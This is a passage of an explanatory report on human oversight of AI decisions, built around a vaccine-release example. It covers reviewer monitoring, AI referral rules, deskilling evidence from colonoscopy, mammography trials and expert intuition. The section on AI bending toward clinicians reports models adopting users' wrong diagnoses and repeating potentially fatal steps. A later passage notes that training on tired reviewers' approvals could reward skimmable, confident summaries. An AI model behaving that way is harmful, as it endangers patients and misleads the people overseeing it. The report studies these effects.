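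Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors canaries, and propose that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They report no trial of this with people who oversee AI agents. Canaries would also make a reviewer's detection rate easier to measure, because an AI that is right 99% of the time makes only about ten errors in 1,000 shipments. The plant could add 20 canaries and know the right answer to each. Even then, a reviewer who caught 12 of the 20 could have a true detection rate of anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

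Planted cases take up working time, and the plant must keep them out of its real batch records. Reviewers may also learn to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could use it to judge performance, and that people may change how they work to score well on it. The same risks apply to the other warning signs they suggest, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same.

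Workload limits are simpler. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, a reviewer with six hours a day for it can handle 30 cases. A plant with 90 cases a day needs three reviewers, unless it lets some cases through without review. Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, shared shifts for long tasks and automatic checks of anything that needs no judgement, such as whether a logger's serial number matches the shipment. They give no trial evidence for these limits either.

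### When the AI bends towards the expert

The measures so far protect the reviewer from the AI's influence, but she can also influence the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions of eight language models. Each model assessed a case alone, then reassessed it after seeing a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps and being told to make its own analysis.

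When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain probably came from copying. When the clinician's list omitted it, the models included it less often, by 5.4 points on average. This loss ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to zero for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

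The misleading lists also contained next steps that could harm the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting.

In another test, a simulated clinician argued with the model about its diagnosis. The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up the right diagnosis for a plausible wrong one |
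|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o agreed with almost any argument. GPT-5 with extended reasoning resisted bad arguments but also rejected most good ones, so a model that resists pressure is not always better to work with. Both models are older than the best ones of late 2026, and they differ enough that a hospital would need to test whichever model it uses.

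An AI's tendency to bend towards the reviewer's view matters most when it serves as a decision partner, because a decision partner is designed for discussion. Suppose the vaccine reviewer tells the AI that the temperature logger was reading too high, and the AI drops its objection to releasing the doses. She may take its agreement as a second opinion when it is only repeating her own view. The AI used by Everett and colleagues did something similar when it answered after the doctor.

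For models that conform easily to the user's view, Lopez and colleagues recommend obtaining the AI's assessment before the clinician enters any reasoning. An organisation can do this and still make the reviewer decide first. The reviewer records her answer where the AI cannot read it, the AI answers from the case file alone, and the system then shows the two side by side. Both original answers should stay on record, because the reviewer or the AI may adopt the other's answer in the discussion that follows.

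The clinician can also admit to being unsure. Misleading input lowered GPT-5's rate of including the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding a sentence in which the clinician expressed doubt reversed that drop and kept the benefit of good input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

Running a model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs worked better against potentially fatal steps. It cut the share of them that the models repeated from 32% to 5% on average. It also discarded some helpful steps and multiplies the computing required.

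### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

An independent reviewer still needs skill, and automation can remove the practice that maintains it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this problem and concerns operators of industrial plants. When a process is automated, the operator's remaining job is to monitor it and take over if it fails. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and the understanding to diagnose the fault.

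The skill needed to take over from an automated system depends on practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has only watched the controls for years may now perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

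The loss of skill can go unnoticed in the early years of automation. Bainbridge observed that the people monitoring the automatic systems of the time had once run the process by hand, and warned that later generations of operators would not have those skills. A vaccine reviewer who has read thousands of logger curves unaided may supervise an AI well for years, but her successor may never have worked without one.

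### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of skill loss from medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting these growths and used it only on some days. The study's 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

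The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the software.

| Period | AI during the procedure | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma (a precancerous growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
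| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on the software become less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when the software was on.

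Other changes could explain the fall, because nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without exposure to AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

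Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

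Detection with the software was also lower than unaided detection had been before, although the difference could be due to chance. The software may have only partly made up for a loss of skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating when they replied to letters about it.

### Studies that found no loss

The Polish study was the only direct evidence Sánchez's review found on unaided skill after exposure to medical AI, but other researchers have looked for the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

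| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after it stopped using the AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore be real but temporary. The Norwegian result also does not rule out some loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one.

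*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, reports no decline in doctors' unaided detection after a centre introduced AI. Doctors who detected more adenomas at the start improved. But the study covered only one centre, its team included developers of the software, and doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

AI may also help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI scored better on quality measures in their later work. The study covered only six doctors and used existing records rather than assigning trainees at random.

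Together, these studies do not establish that AI erodes doctors' skill at colonoscopy, but they give hospitals good reason to measure how well doctors perform without AI, which is the only way to find out whether that performance is falling.

### Overseeing agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, its overseer gets less practice at looking for evidence, comparing explanations and doubting results. She also loses track of what the agent is doing, because she reads its reports instead of handling the case. Both effects make her worse at judging the next report.

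A reviewer's approvals can make an AI agent harder to oversee. Developers may train a model on users' approvals or treat them as a sign of success. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training on those approvals can lead the model to produce more of them.

Critics could reply that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search engine results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to authorise. The difference is real, but their argument rests on research into older automation, early studies of language models and users' own reports. No study they cite follows people overseeing agents for long enough to show a decline in their skill.

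### Practising without the AI

The most direct countermeasure is regular work without AI. In a letter published under the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods without AI, in routine work or simulation. They also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. They argue that a doctor who leaves part of a task to a reliable tool may use that attention better elsewhere, and that this is unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads.

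The Polish study casts some doubt on regular days without AI as a remedy. Its doctors already had such days, and performed 47% of colonoscopies unaided after AI was introduced. If AI did cause the fall in detection, that much unaided practice did not prevent it. Doctors may also need feedback on what they missed, which a day without AI does not provide.

Unaided work can also harm patients or customers. Suppose the vaccine reviewer judges 80 shipments in 100 correctly on her own and 85 with the AI. If she works alone one day in ten, the plant will make about five more wrong decisions per 1,000 shipments than if she always used the AI. The plant could avoid these errors by having her practise on old shipments with known laboratory results instead. This takes only her time, and she learns at once whether she was right.

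Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotation, in which people move between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, though they describe no trial of it. Rotation reduces fatigue and provides practice, but it requires enough staff qualified for each task.

Simulators let people practise failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, where that was impractical, practise on a simulator. But designers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. At the vaccine plant, a simulator could prepare the reviewer for a broken logger or a missing file and exercise her general skill at reading curves, but it could not let her practise on an error that the AI has never made before.

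### Why short experiments miss slow effects

Most trials of AI advice last one session, so their participants have no time to lose a skill or settle into a habit. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They define four effects that a trial should separate. Suppose reviewers at the vaccine plant would make these numbers of right decisions:

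| Reviewers' experience with the AI | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| They have never used it | 80 |
| They are using it for the first time | 87 |
| They have used it for six months and still have it | 84 |
| They have used it for six months and then lose it | 76 |

The immediate effect is a gain of 7 (87 − 80), the only effect a one-session trial can measure. The habituation effect is a loss of 3 (84 − 87) as reviewers grow used to the AI. Together they make up the global effect, the plant's long-run gain of 4 (84 − 80). The skilling effect is a loss of 4 (76 − 80), which appears only when the AI is unavailable.

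A longer trial can still mislead if the same reviewers handle some cases with the AI and some without. After six months, the plant would compare 84 with the AI against 76 without it and credit the AI with a gain of 8. That is twice the true gain, because using the AI has made the reviewers worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this effect has inflated the apparent benefit of AI in some colonoscopy trials.

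Wang and Baiocchi propose separating the effects by randomly assigning reviewers to several groups. Some always have the AI, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. Such a trial needs many reviewers and many months. Their method also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout, so a plant that replaced its model halfway would have trouble distinguishing a change in its reviewers from a change in the AI.

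## Dividing cases between the AI and the reviewer

Most ways of protecting a reviewer's judgement assume that she sees every case. Where the law allows it, an organisation can instead let the AI settle some cases and pass the rest to a person. This is called referral, and it makes sense for cases that the person is more likely than the AI to get right. It saves the reviewer's time and stops her from overturning correct recommendations on cases the AI handles well.

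### The referral rule

The AI should refer a case to the reviewer when the AI's expected cost of error is higher than the reviewer's expected cost of error plus the cost of review. The expected cost of error is the probability of an error multiplied by the cost of that error.

Suppose a wrong decision about a vaccine shipment costs 100, a review costs 2, and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time. Referring a shipment then has an expected cost of 7, with 5 for the reviewer's possible error and 2 for her time. If the AI has an 8% risk of being wrong, deciding alone has an expected cost of 8, so it should refer the shipment. At a 6% risk, the expected cost of deciding alone falls to 6, so the AI should do that. The reviewer would be slightly more accurate on that shipment, but her accuracy would save only 1, which is less than the 2 her review costs.

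Over many shipments, dividing the work this way can lead to fewer errors than if the AI or the reviewer handled every case alone. Suppose that in every 1,000 shipments, the AI has a 2% risk of error on 800, a 6% risk on 150 and a 20% risk on 50.

| Who decides | Wrong decisions | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides all 1,000 | 35 | 3,500 | 0 | 3,500 |
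| The reviewer decides all 1,000 | 50 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| The AI refers the 50 riskiest | 27.5 | 2,750 | 100 | 2,850 |
| The AI refers the 200 riskiest | 26 | 2,600 | 400 | 3,000 |

Referring 50 shipments gives the lowest total cost, although referring 200 would prevent one or two more errors. The result depends on the reviewer being wrong 5% of the time on every kind of shipment, including the hardest.

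### From confidence thresholds to learning to defer

The simplest way to apply the rule is to set thresholds on the AI's confidence. Suppose the AI estimates the probability that a shipment's vaccine doses are too weak. If releasing a weak shipment or destroying a good one costs 100, and a referral costs 7, the AI should release shipments below 7%, reject those above 93% and refer the rest. If destroying a good shipment costs only 20, the upper threshold falls to 65%.

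Fixed thresholds treat the reviewer as equally good at every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, in which the system also learns which cases the person handles well or badly. Their example is a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They also proved that learning to defer gives the same result as a fixed penalty for each referral when the person's expected error is the same on every case.

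The standard mathematical version comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. With a cost for each review, the system is trained to minimise this loss:

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ (1 − *r*(*x*)) × 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *r*(*x*) × (1{*m* ≠ *y*} + *c*) ]

- *x* is the information the AI has about a case, such as the logger curve and stability data.
- *y* is the correct decision.
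- *h*(*x*) is the AI's decision.
- *m* is the reviewer's decision, which may rest on information the AI lacks.
- *r*(*x*) is 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if the AI keeps it.
- 1{…} is 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false.
- *c* is the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error, here 2/100 or 0.02.
- E is the average over all the cases the system will meet.
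- *L* is the average loss per case, which the system makes as small as it can by choosing *h* and *r*.

Only one half of the formula applies to each case. If the AI keeps the case, the loss is 1 when the AI is wrong. If it refers the case, the loss is *c*, plus 1 when the reviewer is wrong. The loss is smallest when the AI refers exactly those cases where its probability of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than *c*. This is the same referral rule as before, with 0.08 compared with 0.05 + 0.02.

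Training needs past cases that include both the correct answer and the reviewer's decision. Standard training methods can't minimise this loss directly, because it jumps between whole values instead of changing smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag add "refer" as a possible answer alongside release, reject and retest. They then train with a smooth substitute for the loss, which rewards "refer" only on past cases that the reviewer got right. They proved that minimising the substitute leads to the same decisions as minimising the original loss, provided there are no limits on data or on what the model can represent.

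A system could also estimate the AI's confidence and the reviewer's separately and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to learn every kind of case. If the reviewer is nearly always right about faulty loggers, a small model works better if it ignores those shipments and learns the others well. This requires training the model and the referral rule together. They expect joint training to help most when data or model capacity is limited, so it may matter less for the large models of late 2026.

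Many organisations cannot retrain the model they buy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves the language model unchanged and learns only when to refer its answers to a reviewer. One signal it uses is how consistently the model answers when asked the same question several times. The system learns how often the answer is right at each level of agreement.

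Researchers have tested these methods mostly on existing datasets with simulated experts. The best field evidence comes from a large breast screening trial, which used a much simpler rule.

### The MASAI mammography trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could determine which scans need a second reading. It randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

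*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI risk scores determined the number of radiologists who read each scan. The software, Transpara 1.7.0, scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10, so the AI cleared no woman by itself. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to turn on the AI's marks on suspicious areas only at the end of their reading.

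The last three rows of the table come from the latest follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
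| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, but the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. Interval cancers are a better test because they include those that screening missed. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's standard of being no more than 20% worse, but it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

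The trial can't separate the effect of allocating readers from the effect of helping them, because the same software chose the number of readers, showed them a risk score and marked suspicious areas. The scores and marks may account for more of the extra cancers found than the allocation does. The results also come from one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a region with a low recall rate.

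The radiologists used their own judgement when the AI flagged a scan. It flagged 1.2% of scans as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women. If they had recalled them all, many more healthy women would have had further tests.

### Letting AI clear scans alone

A Spanish trial of 31,301 women came closer to true referral. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared two strategies on the same women. In standard double reading, two radiologists read every scan independently. In the AI strategy, scans the AI rated low-risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also recalled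 14.8% more women, which failed the trial's standard for recalls. Every woman also had standard double reading, so no scan went unread.

The threshold determines how many cancers such a system misses. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, an earlier study of 2,652 stored scans, simulated several thresholds on a 10-point risk score. Clearing scans that scored 1 or 2 cut the reading by 17% and missed 1% of the cancers that radiologists would have caught. Clearing those that scored up to 5 cut it by 47% and missed 7%. Newer software may save more reading while missing fewer cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), a commentary, describes a study of past Norwegian scans in which sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

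England has started a larger trial of AI in screening, called EDITH. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

The referral rule works only if the AI's stated risk is accurate. An AI is calibrated if its stated risks match how often it is wrong, so that it makes about 8 errors in every 100 shipments it rates at 8%. A plant can check this by grouping past shipments by stated risk and counting the errors in each group. If the AI made errors on 12% of the shipments it rated at 8%, the plant can treat a stated 8% as 12%.

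Good calibration on average can hide a group of cases in which the AI is often wrong. Suppose the AI estimates a 4% chance of error for each of 500 shipments and is wrong about 20 of them, as predicted. But 450 of the shipments used a familiar logger, and the AI was wrong about 9 of those (2%). The other 50 used a new type, and it was wrong about 11 (22%). If the AI refers only shipments with an estimated chance of error above 7%, it keeps all 500, although it should refer every shipment with the new logger.

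Agreement between repeated answers does not solve this, because a language model that always uses the wrong stability table will give the same wrong answer every time. The share of cases given each score can also change when a system moves to a new place. In MASAI, the supplier had set the software to give each score to about a tenth of scans, but only 7.2% scored 10.

Referral can also hide the AI's mistakes. Saketos and colleagues study systems that learn whether an answer was right only when an expert reviews it, so these systems learn nothing from the cases the AI keeps. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time at some level of confidence. There is still about a 35% chance that it will be right in the first ten cases the reviewer checks. If that happens, the system may treat such cases as safe, stop referring them and never detect its error.

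Their remedy is to use a pessimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy, which moves towards the observed accuracy as reviews accumulate, so the system refers more cases at first and fewer later. But the method assumes the AI's accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. If a carrier changes its loggers a year later, the system may already have stopped referring the shipments that would expose the problem. So the plant would still need to retest a random sample of the shipments the AI decides itself.

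### Reviewers who see only hard cases

A reviewer's average error rate can understate her error rate on referred cases, which are usually harder. Suppose the vaccine reviewer's 5% average consists of a 4% error rate on 950 ordinary shipments and a 24% error rate on the 50 that the AI finds hardest. The AI has a 20% risk of error on each of those 50. If the plant paid her to review them, 12 of her errors would replace 10 of the AI's, and total errors would rise from 35, the number if the AI decided everything, to 37.

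She may also judge the same shipment differently when most of the others she sees are suspicious. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists 758 old mammograms, half from women with cancer, without telling them the proportion. The table compares their results with the decisions other radiologists had made about the same mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

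| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| List with 50% cancers, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| List with 50% cancers, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common on the list and became more willing to recall patients. The proportion of cancers may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison involves different radiologists and those in the study could not see earlier scans. That proportion was also probably far higher than it would be on a real referral list.

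This shift can be useful. Hernström and colleagues gave MASAI's radiologists the risk scores partly so that they would look harder at high-risk scans and recall fewer women with low-risk ones. At the vaccine plant, a reviewer who sees only doubtful shipments might catch more weak doses but also reject more good ones. The plant should therefore measure her error rate on referred shipments after referral begins, and reset the threshold if that rate has changed.

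### Queues and tired reviewers

A referral takes the reviewer's time and can delay other cases. Saketos and colleagues add the cost of this delay to the rule, so the threshold for referral rises as the queue grows. Suppose adding a vaccine shipment to the queue would delay the others at a cost of 3. Referring it now costs 10 instead of 7, so the AI should decide a shipment with an 8% risk itself, although it would have referred that shipment on a quiet day.

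Once the queue in their model is full, the AI has to decide every new case itself, however risky. A regulator may find this hard to accept, because a vaccine shipment is no safer on a busy day. A vaccine plant would need another option, such as holding the doses in cold storage until a reviewer is free. The model also assumes that experts are always right, but real reviewers make mistakes and may make more as the work piles up.

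A reviewer's accuracy can change within a few hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If the vaccine reviewer's error rate rose from 5% to 9% during a shift, the AI's threshold for referring a case should rise from 7% to 11%.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how a reviewer's accuracy changes with the number of cases she has already handled, and sets upper and lower limits on her workload. Mou and colleagues instead track whether her recent decisions were right. Their system outperformed standard learning to defer on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts whose accuracy drifted were simulated. Tracking also depends on prompt feedback. They tested delayed and missing feedback, but the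 result of the vaccine's two-week retest would reach the plant too late to show that the reviewer is tired this afternoon.

### Too little data on each reviewer

Even a reviewer's average error rate is hard to measure. If she was wrong about 5 of 100 shipments with known laboratory results, her true error rate could be from about 2% to 11%. The right threshold could then be from about 4% to 13%, so the plant can't tell whether the AI should refer a shipment with an 8% risk. Learning to defer needs even more data because it depends on her error rate for each kind of shipment, and she may have handled only three shipments with a broken logger.

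Pooling the records of several reviewers gives the system more to learn from. Madras and colleagues suggest doing this because people tend to make similar mistakes. Pooling works less well if one reviewer has a rare skill, since the system would underrate her on the cases where she is most useful. Mou and colleagues describe a 2024 method that learns from many experts and then adapts to a new one.

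A system can also learn about reviewers while it operates. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) takes this approach and keeps each reviewer within a long-run limit on workload. Such a system has to send some cases to people who may not be the best choice in order to learn who is good at what. In a regulated operation, it is safer to learn this by having reviewers decide old cases with known results, without the AI's advice.

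## When expert judgement is worth copying

An AI refers a case to the vaccine reviewer because she may judge it better. If so, the plant may also want to copy her judgement, so that colleagues or the AI can apply it to shipments she never sees. Her reasoning would be recorded as rules, cases, a model or written guidance, which is called captured judgement. Before paying for this, the plant needs to know what her judgement adds to its manual, and whether that makes her decisions better.

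### What a manual leaves out

A fire service can put in its manual that crews must leave a building when the roof is about to collapse, but the hard part is knowing when that is. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), a study for the US Army, describes a commander who ordered his men off a factory roof because it felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to a beginner, and firefighters learn to tell sound roofs from weakened ones only by walking on both.

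The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the problem in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to explain how. Polanyi argued that people recognise a face by relying on its features while attending to the whole, and that someone who concentrates on the details of a skill performs it worse, like a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball. He accepted that researchers can identify some of the movements in a skill, but argued that the learner must still discover how to combine them, which is why medical students have to practise diagnosis at the bedside as well as study lists of symptoms.

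Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how scientists learn to build lasers, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but have not, because they keep it secret or don't realise that anyone needs it. The vaccine reviewer may know that one carrier's drivers leave the doors open while unloading, and nobody has asked her.
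- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. A warehouse worker may notice from the weight of a cool box that an ice pack is missing.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Cyclists need it to ride in traffic, and the reviewer needs it to judge what risk her profession would find tolerable.

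Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but sees no foreseeable way of doing so for collective knowledge. But language models follow many rules of language that nobody has spelled out, so a machine may be able to use some collective knowledge that nobody can explain.

Most skills combine all three kinds, and Collins notes that they feel alike to the person who has them. An expert who answers "I just know" may therefore be relying only on a fact about a carrier's drivers.

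In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether more can be learned from what expert maths tutors do than from how they explain it. They compared two sets of guidance on responding to a pupil's mistake. Earlier researchers had produced one by interviewing four expert tutors. GPT-4o wrote the other after reading 320 exchanges, each with a reply from a novice and one from an expert. Novices then responded to new mistakes, and GPT-4o scored their replies out of 10 for usefulness and care.

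| Guidance for novices | Average score compared with experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 lower |
| From interviews with experts | 0.43 lower |
| From GPT-4o, without the exchanges | 0.48 lower |
| From GPT-4o, after reading the exchanges | 0.09 higher |

The result fits Polanyi's claim, but a simpler explanation is that the experts may have known the value of encouragement and presented it badly. GPT-4o's guidance had a clear advantage over the experts' in how caring the replies were, but not in how useful they were. It made encouragement a separate step, while the experts' version listed it among ten possible strategies. No pupil saw the novices' replies, so the experiment can't show which guidance would have helped pupils learn.

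### How experts recognise a situation

Gary Klein, the psychologist who led the fire study, expected commanders to compare options. He and his colleagues interviewed 26 commanders, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. They examined 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. At 127 of these (81%), the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and acted without comparing options.

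Klein and colleagues call this a recognition-primed decision. The expert matches the scene to a familiar type. From that, they know what to look for, what should happen next and how people usually respond. If there is time, they imagine carrying out that response. They go ahead if it would work, and otherwise adjust it or try the next one.

A firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues infer that he had noticed an unusual combination of intense heat, little noise and a fire that water barely affected.

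Another commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a highway sign. He imagined turning her over to attach the standard harness, but rejected the idea because it would endanger her. He rejected a second device for the same reason, then chose a ladder belt, all in under a minute. The belt was too big, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew below. He realised only later that a simple rope would have been better. Recognition helps experts find a workable response quickly, but the response an organisation copies from them may be far from the best.

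The study didn't assess whether the commanders' decisions were correct. It also relied on their memories, and the interviewers often had to suggest the alternatives. Research on nurses who care for newborn babies offers a better check on accuracy. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman report that these nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Interviews about particular babies revealed a range of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Researchers confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and used them to train new staff.

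### Formulas that match or beat experts

A different research tradition began by comparing experts' predictions with statistical ones. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules predicted outcomes such as academic success or reoffending. The rules were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

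*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared predictions by experts and formulas in 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas were better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts were better in 8. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Their advantage was among the largest in predicting college grades, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts.

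When a formula and an expert perform equally well, there is still a reason to use the formula if it costs less. But the formulas were often wrong too, and the analysis covered only predictions about people, so it provides no direct evidence about vaccine shipments.

Meehl also described when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The vaccine reviewer is in the same position when a driver phones to say that the logger fell out of the box. Such exceptions need to be rare and clear-cut, since an expert who finds one in every third case is using unaided judgement again.

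### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, since Kahneman had long studied errors of judgement and Klein had long studied skill, but they found that they mostly agreed. Both accept that intuition is recognition, and they conclude that it deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

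The two traditions conflict mostly because they studied different kinds of problems. Burning buildings and sick babies give reliable warning signs, and the people who deal with them soon learn what happened. The studies in Meehl's tradition mostly concerned outcomes with weak cues. A formula does better there because it can detect a faint pattern across many cases and apply it the same way every time. Formulas can also outperform people in very regular environments, where people already do well but occasionally stop paying attention.

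An expert's confidence is a poor reason to trust their judgement when these conditions aren't met. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate.

Feedback can also mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. A vaccine reviewer has a milder version of this problem because she never learns whether the doses she rejected were sound.

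The table applies both conditions to four kinds of work.

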